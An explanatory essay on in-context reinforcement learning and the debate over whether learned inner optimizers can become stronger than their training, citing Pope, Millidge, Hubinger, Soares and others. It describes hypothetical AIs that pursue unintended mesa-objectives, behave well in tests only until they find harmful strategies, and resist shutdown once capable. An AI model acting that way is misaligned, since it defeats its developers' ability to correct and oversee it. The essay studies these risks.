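# How strong in-context learners can become compared with the training that produced them

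## In-context learners and ways to measure their strength

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to get better at a task by using information in its input, without any change to its weights. The weights are the numbers set by training that determine how the network turns input into output. A language model learns in context when a user gives it a few English sentences with their French translations, then another English sentence, and it responds with the French. A simulated agent does so when it finds a hidden target by chance on its first attempt and goes almost straight there on its second. Both cases involve two learning processes. Outer training, usually some form of gradient descent, slowly adjusts the weights over many tasks. The trained network then runs a faster learning procedure, called the inner learner, on each new task.

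Researchers disagree about how strong inner learners can become. The question matters for AI risk because training might produce a network that itself runs an optimization process, with an objective its programmers never specified, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). If capable learning and goal pursuit arose this way, developers would not be shaping them directly. The essay *What is inner alignment?* adds that the learned goal might be hard to find by inspecting the network.

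### The two loops

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end.

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the policy by changing the weights, which takes many episodes. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted that the best Atari results of the time took tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of nonstop play, while a human player had needed two hours. They attributed the gap largely to the lack of a good prior, since the agent starts each game with no prior knowledge of games.

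Meta-reinforcement learning tries to supply the prior by training the learning procedure itself. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot chef. Every kitchen has a different layout, so a single fixed policy would not work in all of them, and training from scratch in a customer's home would be slow and possibly dangerous. The developers instead train the robot in many kitchens and score it on how well it adapts to each. The task distribution is the range of training kitchens and how often each occurs. The outer loop runs across kitchens and changes the weights. The inner loop runs within one kitchen over a trial, which is the series of episodes on one task during which the inner learner can improve.

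An agent of this kind cannot act on its current observation alone. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write its policy as

$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_t, C_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the current state, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $C_t$ is the context, in the simplest case everything the agent has seen, done and received on this task so far. The weights stay put while the context grows, so the same network can behave differently at step 500 than at step 5. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, whose method trains a network to predict the actions in another algorithm's learning histories, go as far as calling any policy that depends on a long enough history an algorithm. That sounds like wordplay, but it is fair: a learning algorithm also takes in a history of experience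 and returns the next thing to do.

A recurrent network compresses its context into a hidden state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it rewrites at every step. A transformer, the design behind current language models, reads recent input directly, up to a limit called the context window. Either design can count as an in-context learner. The defining constraint, according to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), is that the agent must adapt through its context and not through gradient updates. This excludes some well-known related methods, such as Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which uses outer training to find good starting weights and then changes those weights by gradient steps on each new task.

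### RL², the model case

The cleanest example of the two loops dates from November 2016, when two groups described nearly the same method. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, named theirs RL², for fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, at DeepMind, called theirs deep meta-reinforcement learning. (Their words for the units of experience are swapped: Wang and colleagues call the whole run on one task an "episode" and a single choice within it a "trial". The usage here follows Duan and colleagues.)

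In each trial of RL², the experimenters draw a task at random from the task distribution and reset the hidden state of a recurrent network. At each step, the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode, then updates its hidden state and picks an action. When an episode ends, the agent returns to a starting position but keeps its hidden state, so whatever the network has stored about the task remains available. The experimenters reset the hidden state only when the trial ends and a new task begins.

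After a batch of such trials, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights so as to raise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right],$$

which is the expected reward over a whole trial of $H$ episodes with $T$ steps each, averaged over tasks $M$ from the task distribution $p(M)$. The factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for somewhat less.

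Because the sum runs across episodes, an agent can explore in the first episode and earn enough extra reward in the second to make up for the slow start. If the sum stopped at the end of each episode, the agent would gain nothing from finding things out for the next one. Outer training therefore favours weights that make the network explore and then use what it found, without anyone writing an exploration rule. The policy that maximizes $J$ is the Bayes-optimal learner for the task distribution, meaning the one with the best average result on it. Beck and colleagues describe RL² as approximating that policy directly. Any guarantee covers only that distribution.

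Duan and colleagues tried this on small mazes that the agent saw in first-person view, with two episodes per maze. On 1,000 test configurations generated separately from the training ones, the average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. These figures come from their best training run, and results varied widely between runs. They also let the agent continue for three episodes beyond the two that outer training had scored, and the average path gradually lengthened to 43.9 steps by the fifth episode. The agent sometimes forgot where the target had been and explored again, so it still had room to improve.

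Wang and colleagues focused more on what kind of procedure the network had learned. They froze the weights after training, so any further improvement had to come from changes in the hidden state, and they found that the inner learner need not resemble the algorithm that produced it. In one experiment, the chance of a payoff drifted quickly on some tasks and slowly on others, and the network's behaviour fitted a learner that adjusts its learning rate to match. In another, they trained the network with a model-free algorithm, which estimates how good actions are without building a model of the environment, yet the network's choices showed the pattern that neuroscientists usually interpret as planning with such a model. Wang and colleagues warned that the pattern can be interpreted in other ways, so the result is probably best treated as suggestive.

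### Learning from examples and learning by trial and error

In language models, in-context learning first drew wide attention in a different form. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a prompt containing solved examples and asked it to complete one more. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, because that was how many fit in the model's context window of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They used "in-context learning" as a name for the inner loop of meta-learning, with ordinary pre-training on text as the outer loop. They left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch in these cases or recognizes one from its training, and that question has still not been fully settled.

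In a prompt of this sort, someone else has picked the examples, and each one shows a right answer. Learning by trial and error, or in-context reinforcement learning, is harder in two ways. First, a reward measures only how good the agent's own action was, so the agent has to guess whether another would have been better. Second, the agent's actions determine what data it gets, so it has to explore. Beck and colleagues treat this as the main difference between meta-learning on fixed datasets and meta-reinforcement learning.

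In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, exploring well meant accepting a lower immediate reward to gain information. The task was a bandit problem, which is a row of levers ("arms") with unknown payoffs. The agent had eleven arms and five pulls. Nine arms paid 1, one target arm paid 5, and the last arm paid between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount indicating which arm was the target. This informative arm pays 0.55 on average, while a blind guess among the others pays 1.4. But an agent that pulls it first can collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an expected total of 20.55. Trying the ordinary arms one by one until the target turns up gives an expected total of 11. The trained network pulled the informative arm first and then went to the target. Two standard bandit algorithms, which are not built to exploit a link between arms, did not find this strategy.

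Language models can be put in the trial-and-error position too. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, describe the context before attempt $t$ as a list of everything so far,

$$C_t = (\phi(\tau_1, r_1), \ldots, \phi(\tau_{t-1}, r_{t-1})),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the record of attempt $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\phi$ is whatever rule turns the two into text. Agent systems differ mainly in $\phi$. Some paste in the raw record, while others have the model write a summary or a lesson first.

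A model whose scores rise over a run of attempts may be learning from reward, but it could also be picking up the format of the task or copying earlier attempts. The obvious way to check is to remove the reward. When Wang and colleagues removed it from their network's inputs on the bandit tasks and left everything else the same, performance dropped to chance, so that network, at least, was learning from the reward.

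### Four measures of strength

Discussions of inner learners often focus on how much "optimization power" they have. Hubinger and colleagues define this as the number of times an optimizer cuts the space of possible policies in half. Narrowing 1,024 candidate policies to one takes ten halvings, or ten bits. The definition is clear but hard to apply to a trained network, since nobody can count the policies the network has ruled out by step 300. For comparing learners, it is more useful to split optimization power into four quantities that people can measure separately.

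Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given score. Asymptotic performance is the score it settles at when it has ample experience. These two come apart easily. Suppose two learners face the same new game, scored from 0 to 100 (the numbers are invented):

| | Score after 10 episodes | Score after 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 60 | 65 |
| Learner B | 15 | 90 |

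A is far ahead after ten episodes, so it is the better choice for anyone who gets only ten attempts at the game. By a thousand episodes, B is far ahead. If A has levelled off at 65, it has the weaker asymptotic performance and will never reach 80, even though it reaches 50 sooner than B. A claim about sample efficiency therefore has to name its target score.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on small, randomly generated decision problems against human-designed algorithms for such problems. With 10 episodes per problem, RL² collected an average total reward of 156.2, and the best human-designed algorithm collected 150.2. With 100 episodes, RL² collected 1,913.7 and the best human-designed algorithm collected 1,973.9. These totals cover the whole trial, so they mix early and late performance and only roughly indicate where each learner would settle. Duan and colleagues thought RL² won the short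 trials because it began exploiting the information it had sooner, when there was too little data to estimate the whole problem. They attributed the shortfall in longer trials to outer training, which gets harder as trials get longer.

Some evidence that outer training was at fault comes from a bandit problem with 50 arms and 500 pulls. RL² scored 438.9, well short of the 463.7 achieved by a method called the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate its choices, so the network could hold a better learner than the one that outer training by reward had found.

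Breadth is the range of tasks on which a learner does well. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on two-armed bandits whose payoffs were linked, so that a good left arm meant a bad right one, and others on bandits with independent arms. The networks trained on linked arms did better than the others on linked arms and worse on independent ones. Beck and colleagues see a general tradeoff in which meta-learning requires more training data and produces a less general learner, but one that needs fewer samples to learn a task. A learner can therefore do very well on the distribution it was trained on and poorly outside it.

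The last measure is computation, the amount of calculation a learner spends on a decision or on a whole trial. It doesn't directly measure how good the results are. An RL² network does the same amount of calculation at every step, however hard the step is. Training can use far more computation than the finished learner uses in a trial. For the decision problems above, Duan and colleagues ran up to 10,000 rounds of weight updates with a batch size of 250,000, while the longest trial the finished learner faced was 1,000 steps.

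"Weak", then, can mean slow to learn, poor in final performance, narrow, or given little computation, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. "Short-horizon" is a separate criticism with two senses. A learner's memory horizon is how far back it can use its experience, and its planning horizon is how far in the future the results it acts for can be. In the maze experiments, the hidden state had to retain the target's position for up to 500 steps, over two episodes of 250 steps each. The planning horizon was shorter because Duan and colleagues discounted rewards by 1 percent per step, so a reward 250 steps away counted for about 8 percent of an immediate one, and a reward after the end of the trial counted for nothing.

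## The argument that in-context learners are weak and short-horizon

Much of the worry about inner learners comes from a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection, a slow outer process, produced brains that learn within a lifetime, and human abilities then grew far faster than selection could have built them. If gradient descent likewise produces an inner learner, AI capabilities might also jump suddenly, and the methods that keep AI systems safe might fail at the same time. People in AI safety call this scenario the sharp left turn. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepted that the human jump happened but argued that its cause is absent from AI training.

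### Why human abilities jumped

Pope's explanation is that in most species, the animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps, but what they learn is lost when they die. Only a slight change in gene frequencies carries over. But human culture passes some of what one generation learned to the next, so knowledge could build up at a rate set by the brain's learning speed instead of evolution's.

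To estimate the size of the effect, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365.25 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \times 10^9.$$

Pope estimates that each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. If culture preserves 1 part in 10,000 of what a brain learns, each generation keeps the equivalent of about 126,000 updates. Pope rounds this and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

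The multiplication is right, and culture would still be about 126 times faster than evolution even if it preserved only 1 part in 10 million. The shakier assumption is that one update in one brain equals one step of evolution. Pope thinks this overrates evolution, since the brain is probably the better learner. But a generation of selection acts on many genes across a whole population, and it isn't obvious how to compare that with half a second of one person's experience. The figure of 100,000 is best read as an illustration of a large gap.

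In Pope's account, individual brains improved smoothly as they became larger or more efficient, and the breadth of human ability came mostly from culture. Each generation learned from a larger and better body of "training data" than the one before. He concludes that evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to become suddenly more general without a matching expansion of their training data.

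### Three conditions for a repeat

According to Pope, an AI developer could reproduce the human jump, by the same mechanism, only by doing all of the following:

1. Deliberately build an obvious inner optimizer whose own objective makes no mention of human values. (In the human case the inner optimizer is the brain, and its objective makes no mention of reproductive fitness.)
2. Give the inner optimizer roughly billions of times more optimization power than the outer one.
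3. Let the inner optimizer run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer one. (Evolution does not step in when a brain learns something that harms its owner's fitness.)

Pope compares this to building a car with landmines for hubcaps. He argues that even a developer who cared only about capabilities would avoid it, because it wastes computation. The best way known to turn computation into capabilities is one large training run, and splitting the same computation over millions of small learners that are soon deleted would produce far less capability. He doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4's design and training used as much computation as the final run.

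One might object that AI developers waste learning too, since they train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses geometrically more computation than the one before, so there is little to recover. Suppose the factor is ten (the number is only for illustration). All the earlier models together then used

$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{1000} + \cdots = \frac{1}{9}$$

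of the newest model's computation, and reusing all of it perfectly would add about 11 percent. If the factor were only two, perfect reuse would at most double the total. Either gain is tiny next to a factor of 100,000.

Pope also suggests a rule of thumb for detecting an evolution-style inner optimizer built by accident, which is to look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer optimizer does. This is hard to apply to an in-context learner because its weights never change in use, so the answer depends on whether its hidden state or context should count as parameters. The second condition raises the same difficulty for current language models.

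None of this is a claim that inner learners must be weak. Pope denies that evolution is evidence for a sudden jump, but he thinks progress could still be very fast if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out new training data that gives them useful capabilities. He expects progress by either route to be less abrupt than the human jump, and he expects limits on how far an AI can improve its training data without running new experiments.

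### The evidence from meta-learning

Pope supports his second condition with results on Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), the method that uses outer training to find good starting weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced it. For each task $i$, the inner loop starts from the shared weights $\theta$ and takes one or more gradient steps on a few examples:

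$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the error on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer loop then changes $\theta$ to reduce the error that remains after those steps, measured on fresh examples and summed over tasks. Because MAML changes weights, any lesson from it about in-context learners is indirect.

Pope estimates that MAML's inner loop uses 10 to 40 times as much computation as its outer loop. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) examined whether MAML works through rapid learning or feature reuse. In rapid learning, the inner steps substantially reshape the network for each task. In feature reuse, the starting weights already pick out useful features of the input, and the inner steps change little.

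The main test used MiniImageNet, a set of photographs. The network had to sort pictures into five classes it had not seen in training, given one or five labelled examples of each class. During training, each outer step covered 4 tasks with 5 inner steps each, or 20 in total. Even in this method, which was designed around its inner loop, the ratio of inner to outer steps was 50 million times smaller than one billion.

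Raghu and colleagues then removed the inner loop in two steps. The first, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), updates only the network's final layer, which has to change because the outputs stand for different classes in each task. The second, NIL ("no inner loop"), drops the final layer after training and classifies a new picture by how closely its features match those of the labelled examples.

| Inner loop on MiniImageNet | Accuracy, one example per class | Accuracy, five examples per class |
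|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Final layer only (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| None after ANIL training (NIL) | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| None in training or afterwards | 38.3% | 43.0% |
| None, with an untrained network | 32.9% | 43.2% |

The first three rows are close to one another, which favours feature reuse. ANIL also did about as well as MAML or better on three simulated control tasks. Pope says that removing almost all of the inner loop's computation, or even the whole loop, left performance about the same. The first claim is correct, although the speedup was moderate, at 1.7 times per training step and 4.1 times per inference step. The second is correct only if the loop is removed after training. When Raghu and colleagues also left it out during training, accuracy fell by about 10 points with one example per class and 19 points with five. With five examples, the trained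 network did no better than an untrained one.

Raghu and colleagues also considered networks that read the labelled examples as input, which are much closer to in-context learners. Such a network can read all the examples together, letting them jointly shape how it treats the task, or it can process each one separately and simply compare features. If task-specific learning mattered a lot, joint reading should improve accuracy a lot. In published results for one such design, joint reading raised accuracy from 41.2 to 44.2 percent. In a later comparison of different methods, the best figures were 49.3 percent with joint reading and 48.2 percent without it. Raghu and colleagues concluded that feature reuse dominated in these networks too.

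Apart from the three control tasks, this evidence comes from image tasks in which the new classes belonged to the same collection as the old ones, so good general features could account for most of the performance. *Meta-ticket* (2022) notes that when the test tasks come from another domain, both MAML and ANIL are outperformed by BOIL, a variant that freezes the final layer and forces the rest of the network to adapt. A maze with a hidden target differs even more from the image tasks, since no feature learned in advance can contain the target's position. The meta-learning evidence therefore supports Pope's doubts about compute-intensive inner loops on familiar tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks where the agent has to find something out.

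### Direct and amortised optimization

A second, more general reason to expect limits comes from *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay by Beren Millidge for the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimizer works out a solution to each new problem when it meets it. The standard example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and countermoves. An amortised optimizer instead applies a mapping from problems to solutions that it learned in training. The name comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over many periods. Similarly, the learner does a lot of computation once, in training, and then needs little for each use.

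In simplified notation, a direct optimizer facing problem $x$ computes

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a U(x, a),$$

where $U(x,a)$ is the value of answer $a$. An amortised optimizer fits a function $f_\theta$ in advance to a dataset $D$ of problems and solutions,

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,a) \in D} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), a),$$

and from then on just returns $f_{\theta^*}(x)$. With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer finds the best answer. The amortised one converges on the best prediction of the answer given its data, which may be a different thing.

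Millidge concludes that a direct optimizer with enough computation can behave in ways arbitrarily different from anything it did before. An amortized optimizer depends on its training data and on how well its learned function generalizes, and he thinks current neural networks almost certainly cannot generalize accurately to cases arbitrarily far outside their training. He also expects an amortized optimizer's capabilities to follow the power laws observed in generative models, with sharply diminishing returns to more data and computation. This would make sudden jumps in capability from very little data unlikely.

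He places almost all contemporary machine learning on the amortised side. Important exceptions include AlphaGo, a Go program that combined search with learned networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. Humans seem to use both kinds of optimization, acting from habit on familiar tasks and planning when a problem is new and important enough. He sees step-by-step reasoning in language models as a very basic form of direct optimization, and thinks a mostly amortised hybrid is the most likely design for human-level AI.

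In RL², outer training produces an in-context learner by fitting a mapping from histories of experience to actions, so the network is amortised. But the mapping is itself a learning procedure, and its output depends on facts about the new task that were not in any dataset. Limits on the mapping therefore limit how the network learns, but not directly what it can find out.

### The wider argument as premises

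The broader optimistic view combines these points with some that neither Pope nor Millidge makes. It can be put as five steps:

1. An inner learner can use only the experience its context holds and the computation the network does while reading it.
2. The data in outer training limit how well, and on how wide a range of tasks, the inner learner learns.
3. An inner learner trained to imitate a source algorithm (the algorithm that generated its training histories) rarely beats it.
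4. So a system's capabilities and goals come mainly from outer training.
5. Developers control outer training.

If all five hold, dangerous capabilities and goals would mostly arise during training, which developers can watch and correct, rather than inside a context, where they might miss them.

**The context limit.** Steven Byrnes states premise 1 clearly in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, though he rejects the optimistic conclusion. He notes that thinking about a hard scientific problem for ten minutes changes a person's brain, and that the changes from the first five minutes are essential to the next five. Today's language models do not edit their weights while they think. Byrnes believes this is relevant to whether a future AI could keep getting more capable without new data from humans, but he treats it as a fact about current language models and expects the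 most powerful AI to work differently.

Millidge thinks it is hard for a powerful search to form inside a standard network, because the network makes each prediction in a single pass of fixed length, with no loops or branching. He is fairly uncertain about this. Language models can already learn to solve linear regression problems from examples, possibly by running something like gradient descent internally. A model that writes out intermediate text can also carry a computation over many passes.

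Premise 1 supports the "short-horizon" charge only for the memory horizon. A network that forgets everything older than an hour could still act to bring about results a year away, if its weights already favoured such results. Showing that its planning horizon is short requires the further claim that outer training never rewarded anything distant. Premise 1 itself could be tested by giving the same experience to two copies of a network, training the weights of one on it and letting the other only read it. If the copy that only read the experience ended up with an equal or better final score, even after the experience no longer fit in its context window, the premise would be wrong.

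**The data limit.** Millidge states premise 2 most directly. He imagines asking a language model to write out a textbook from the year 2100 that contains the solution to AI alignment. A model trained on present-day internet text learns which texts are likely to appear there. Those texts can include human speculation about such a textbook but not the real one, so better training brings the model closer to the speculation. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, by Marino, Piché and colleagues, makes the narrower point that in reinforcement learning for continuous control, a network that maps directly to a policy can miss the best one and explore too little.

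Millidge also says that amortised systems have poor sample efficiency, since an amortised chess player would need millions of games while a search program needs only the rules and a lot of computation. This objection is about how much data outer training needs. An inner learner can need a lot of data to train and still learn quickly once trained, as RL² did when it shortened its path through a new maze on the second episode.

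A serious counterexample to premise 2 would be a network that starts near chance on a kind of task far from its training and reaches a high score through experience in context. The low start matters because a high starting score might only mean that the task was more familiar than it looked.

Premise 3 extends Millidge's reasoning to Algorithm Distillation and similar methods. A network that predicted a source algorithm's actions perfectly would do exactly as well as the source. Millidge thinks a model could outperform its data only if its generalization errors happened to help, and that this should become less likely as models improve. He was writing about language models and human text, so applying his argument to source algorithms is an inference. That inference fits one result from Duan and colleagues, whose network matched the Gittins index when they trained it to imitate that method.

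The premise doesn't apply to a network trained on reward, because it has no source to copy. In theory, such a network can at best match the Bayes-optimal learner for its task distribution, which can perform far better than any algorithm in use. For imitation, if a network trained only on a source's histories settled at a higher score than the source on the same tasks, with ample experience for both, that would show that the source doesn't limit final performance. Reaching the same score in fewer episodes would show only better sample efficiency.

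**From weak learning to outer training.** Pope comes close to premise 4 when he writes that current models get their values and goal-directed behaviour much more from training data than from architecture or training settings, but he is comparing data with design choices, not outer training with in-context learning. Premise 4 also does not follow from the first three premises alone, because a learner can be worse than the training that produced it and still acquire a lot over a long enough run. Every inner learner owes its ability to outer training in some sense, so the premise has to mean that outer training supplies the capabilities and goals themselves, not just a procedure for acquiring them later. This could be tested by giving two copies of a network, with identical weights, long and different experiences. If they ended up with very different abilities or aims, premise 4 would be false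 for that network.

**Developer control.** Premise 5 has the most explicit defenders. In "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. In passages that Byrnes quotes, they argue that gradient descent would work against a secret plan to kill the developers, because training could repurpose the circuitry behind the plan to improve performance. They also say that developers fully control an AI's inputs and can reset its memory to repeat an experiment exactly. In "AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse", Pope gives three more reasons why AIs should be easier to control than humans: there are more ways to influence them, they have fewer rights to resist, and research on controlling them is far easier.

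Byrnes finds many of these claims plausible for systems trained like current language models. He objects that they would fail for a system that keeps changing its weights as it works, because every experiment would alter the system being studied. The claims have a different gap for in-context learners, because gradient descent can remove a goal only if the goal affects behaviour during training, and it has no effect on anything the network picks up from its context after training. Premise 5 would be doubtful if developers trained against a known unwanted goal, saw it disappear from every test, and then found it again when the system was in use.

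## The argument that a learned learner can outgrow its training

People who expect strong inner learners start from the same two loops as the optimists but disagree with them about what outer training tends to produce. Hubinger and colleagues made their case in the most detail. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the optimizing and the cap itself doesn't search. They call a trained network that does search a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*) and the objective of its search the mesa-objective.

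A mesa-optimizer isn't quite the same as an inner learner, because a network could search through plans using a fixed model of the world and never get better at anything, while an inner learner could improve without searching. The categories can overlap, though. Hubinger and colleagues cite Duan and colleagues' work as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms.

### Why training might favour search

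Finding a good policy takes some minimum amount of optimization, which can be amortised in training or done while the network is in use. Training has to tune the network for every situation it might meet, while a search during use only has to deal with the current one.

Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a toy model. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend. Building a network that can supply $x$ bits of its own in each situation costs $f(x)$, and training spreads the remainder over all $N$ situations. The best choice of $x$ is then

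$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

An extra bit of search is worth building whenever it costs training less than $N$ bits. Here is what happens with some invented numbers, $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$:

| Kinds of situation | Bits from search | Bits from tuning, per situation | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

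As variety grows, search comes to contribute more than tuning, as Hubinger and colleagues conclude. But the total also falls in this example, from about 1,000 bits per situation to 100. Search contributes more in the last row because tuning is spread over so many situations, and training still limits how strong the search can be. (The network's computation also limits it in use, as Hubinger and colleagues note.) So the model gives a reason to expect networks that search, but not to expect the search to be stronger than the training that produced it. The model also assumes that nothing useful carries over between situations, whereas Raghu and colleagues found that features carried over very well between image tasks.

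The other main argument concerns compression. Training tends to produce simple networks, and a general method can be simpler than a list of its results. For example, a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a record of every turn in one long, complicated maze. Training on that maze alone might therefore produce a general maze solver.

Hubinger and colleagues also list pressures against learned search. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance, so training might never reach the complete one. A penalty on running time favours answers worked out in advance. They thought a network of highly tuned heuristics was the more likely result for many systems of 2019, which used far more computation in training than in use. They expected memory to help search but described networks that store information across episodes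 as hypothetical, although RL² already did this within a trial.

### Skill that outlasts its purpose

Even if training produces a capable search, the search may have the wrong objective. Training scores a network on its behaviour, so two objectives that lead to the same behaviour get the same score. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its training equally well. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent's capability might generalize without its objective, so that it navigates skilfully to the red objects.

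Another of their examples is more relevant to learning in use. A cleaning robot aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly treats the dirt it removes as destroyed. It cleans well until it corrects the mistake. Similarly, a system might know only a simple, harmless way to pursue its objective until it has run long enough to find a complicated, harmful one. The strength of the inner learner matters a great deal in such cases, because the system's good behaviour in tests depends on what it has not yet worked out.

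Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), included this kind of failure in his forecast of a sharp left turn. He expects some team eventually to build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. It probably wouldn't need explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He predicts that the good behaviour instilled by training would prove shallow at the same point.

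Soares's main reason is an asymmetry between capabilities and goals. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and those lessons keep working in new domains. He calls this pull toward general capability an attractor well. The lessons don't determine what the system uses its thinking for, and he sees no comparable force pulling it toward the goals its developers had in mind. He also argues that most goals give a capable system a reason to avoid being shut down, so greater capability would work against any training to accept shutdown.

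Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains AIs in games and simulations. The AIs follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Soares expects that when the AIs' capabilities later jump, their training against wishful thinking will still hold, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but their training to accept shutdown will fail.

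His prediction does not require the AI to redesign itself, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their brains. The new ability could also come from another round of training instead of learning in context, so evidence that in-context learners are weak would rule out only one route to the scenario.

The forecast is hard to test in advance. Soares says he is summarizing his position more than arguing for it, and he doesn't count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it. He says his mind could be changed by a technical understanding of intelligence, or by AI passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds. That leaves the human case as his main evidence. Natural selection favoured hunger and sexual desire because they spread genes, but when humans became able to understand this,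 they did not make spreading genes their goal, and they invented condoms.

### Whether the human case is evidence

Because Pope traced the human jump to a cause absent from AI training, he concluded that forecasts about AI should not refer to evolution at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from historical comparison. He imagines the opposite history, in which civilization took millions of years of steady progress and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He argues that anyone who knew of such a history would surely worry less about AI, so the actual history must be some reason to worry more.

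Pope answered in terms of probability. Let $J$ be the human jump and $G$ the hypothesis that general features of optimization cause such jumps. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(G \mid J)}{P(\neg G \mid J)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)} \times \frac{P(J \mid G)}{P(J \mid \neg G)}.$$

The human case supports Soares only if the last fraction is well above 1. Pope thinks evolution wasted so much learning that a jump was almost certain with or without $G$. If so, the fraction is about 1 and the jump barely changes the odds. Mowshowitz agreed that if the outcome was that predictable, people should stop citing evolution and discuss the mechanisms directly, but he doubted that it was. They disagree about $P(J \mid \neg G)$, which depends on whether Pope is right about the history.

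Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's three conditions for a repeat are too strict. He argues that an inner optimizer nobody meant to build could be as dangerous as a deliberate one, and that it would only need to be better than the outer process at whatever matters, not billions of times more powerful. Supervision might also fail, as it did with human culture, which reproductive fitness constrains but hasn't kept aligned with reproduction. Pope replied that his conditions describe only a repeat of the human jump by the same mechanism. He did word them that way, so ruling them out doesn't rule out a sharp left turn with some other cause.

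### What culture did

In Pope's history, evolution made almost no use of passing on learned knowledge until humans appeared. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, considers this somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals pass on information without genes, for example by teaching their young or by leaving them an altered environment, as beavers do with dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. Kulveit argues that these "mirror neurons" provide a high-capacity channel for imitation. If passing on more learning was so valuable, it is odd that animals with this channel did not use it for that purpose.

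Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, a second search in which practices spread and compete across many brains. Something small could have triggered it. In his thought experiment, a human ancestor who repeats the right 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. Even a large capacity for imitation doesn't help until someone happens to find those bits, and then things change abruptly. Kulveit presents this as a possibility that nobody knows enough to rule out, not as a claim about what happened.

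Pope replied that the animal channels were already at their limit. Roughly, if evolution adds $e$ units of useful information per generation and parents can pass on a fixed extra amount $k$, a species has

$$I(g) = eg + k$$

after $g$ generations. The extra amount raises the line without making it steeper. In humans, the amount passed on kept growing, so learning within lifetimes began to add to the slope. Kulveit answered that mirror neurons seem to have capacity to spare, so something else must have held animals back. Pope also said that he meant wasted learning to be a necessary condition for the jump, and that other conditions might be needed too.

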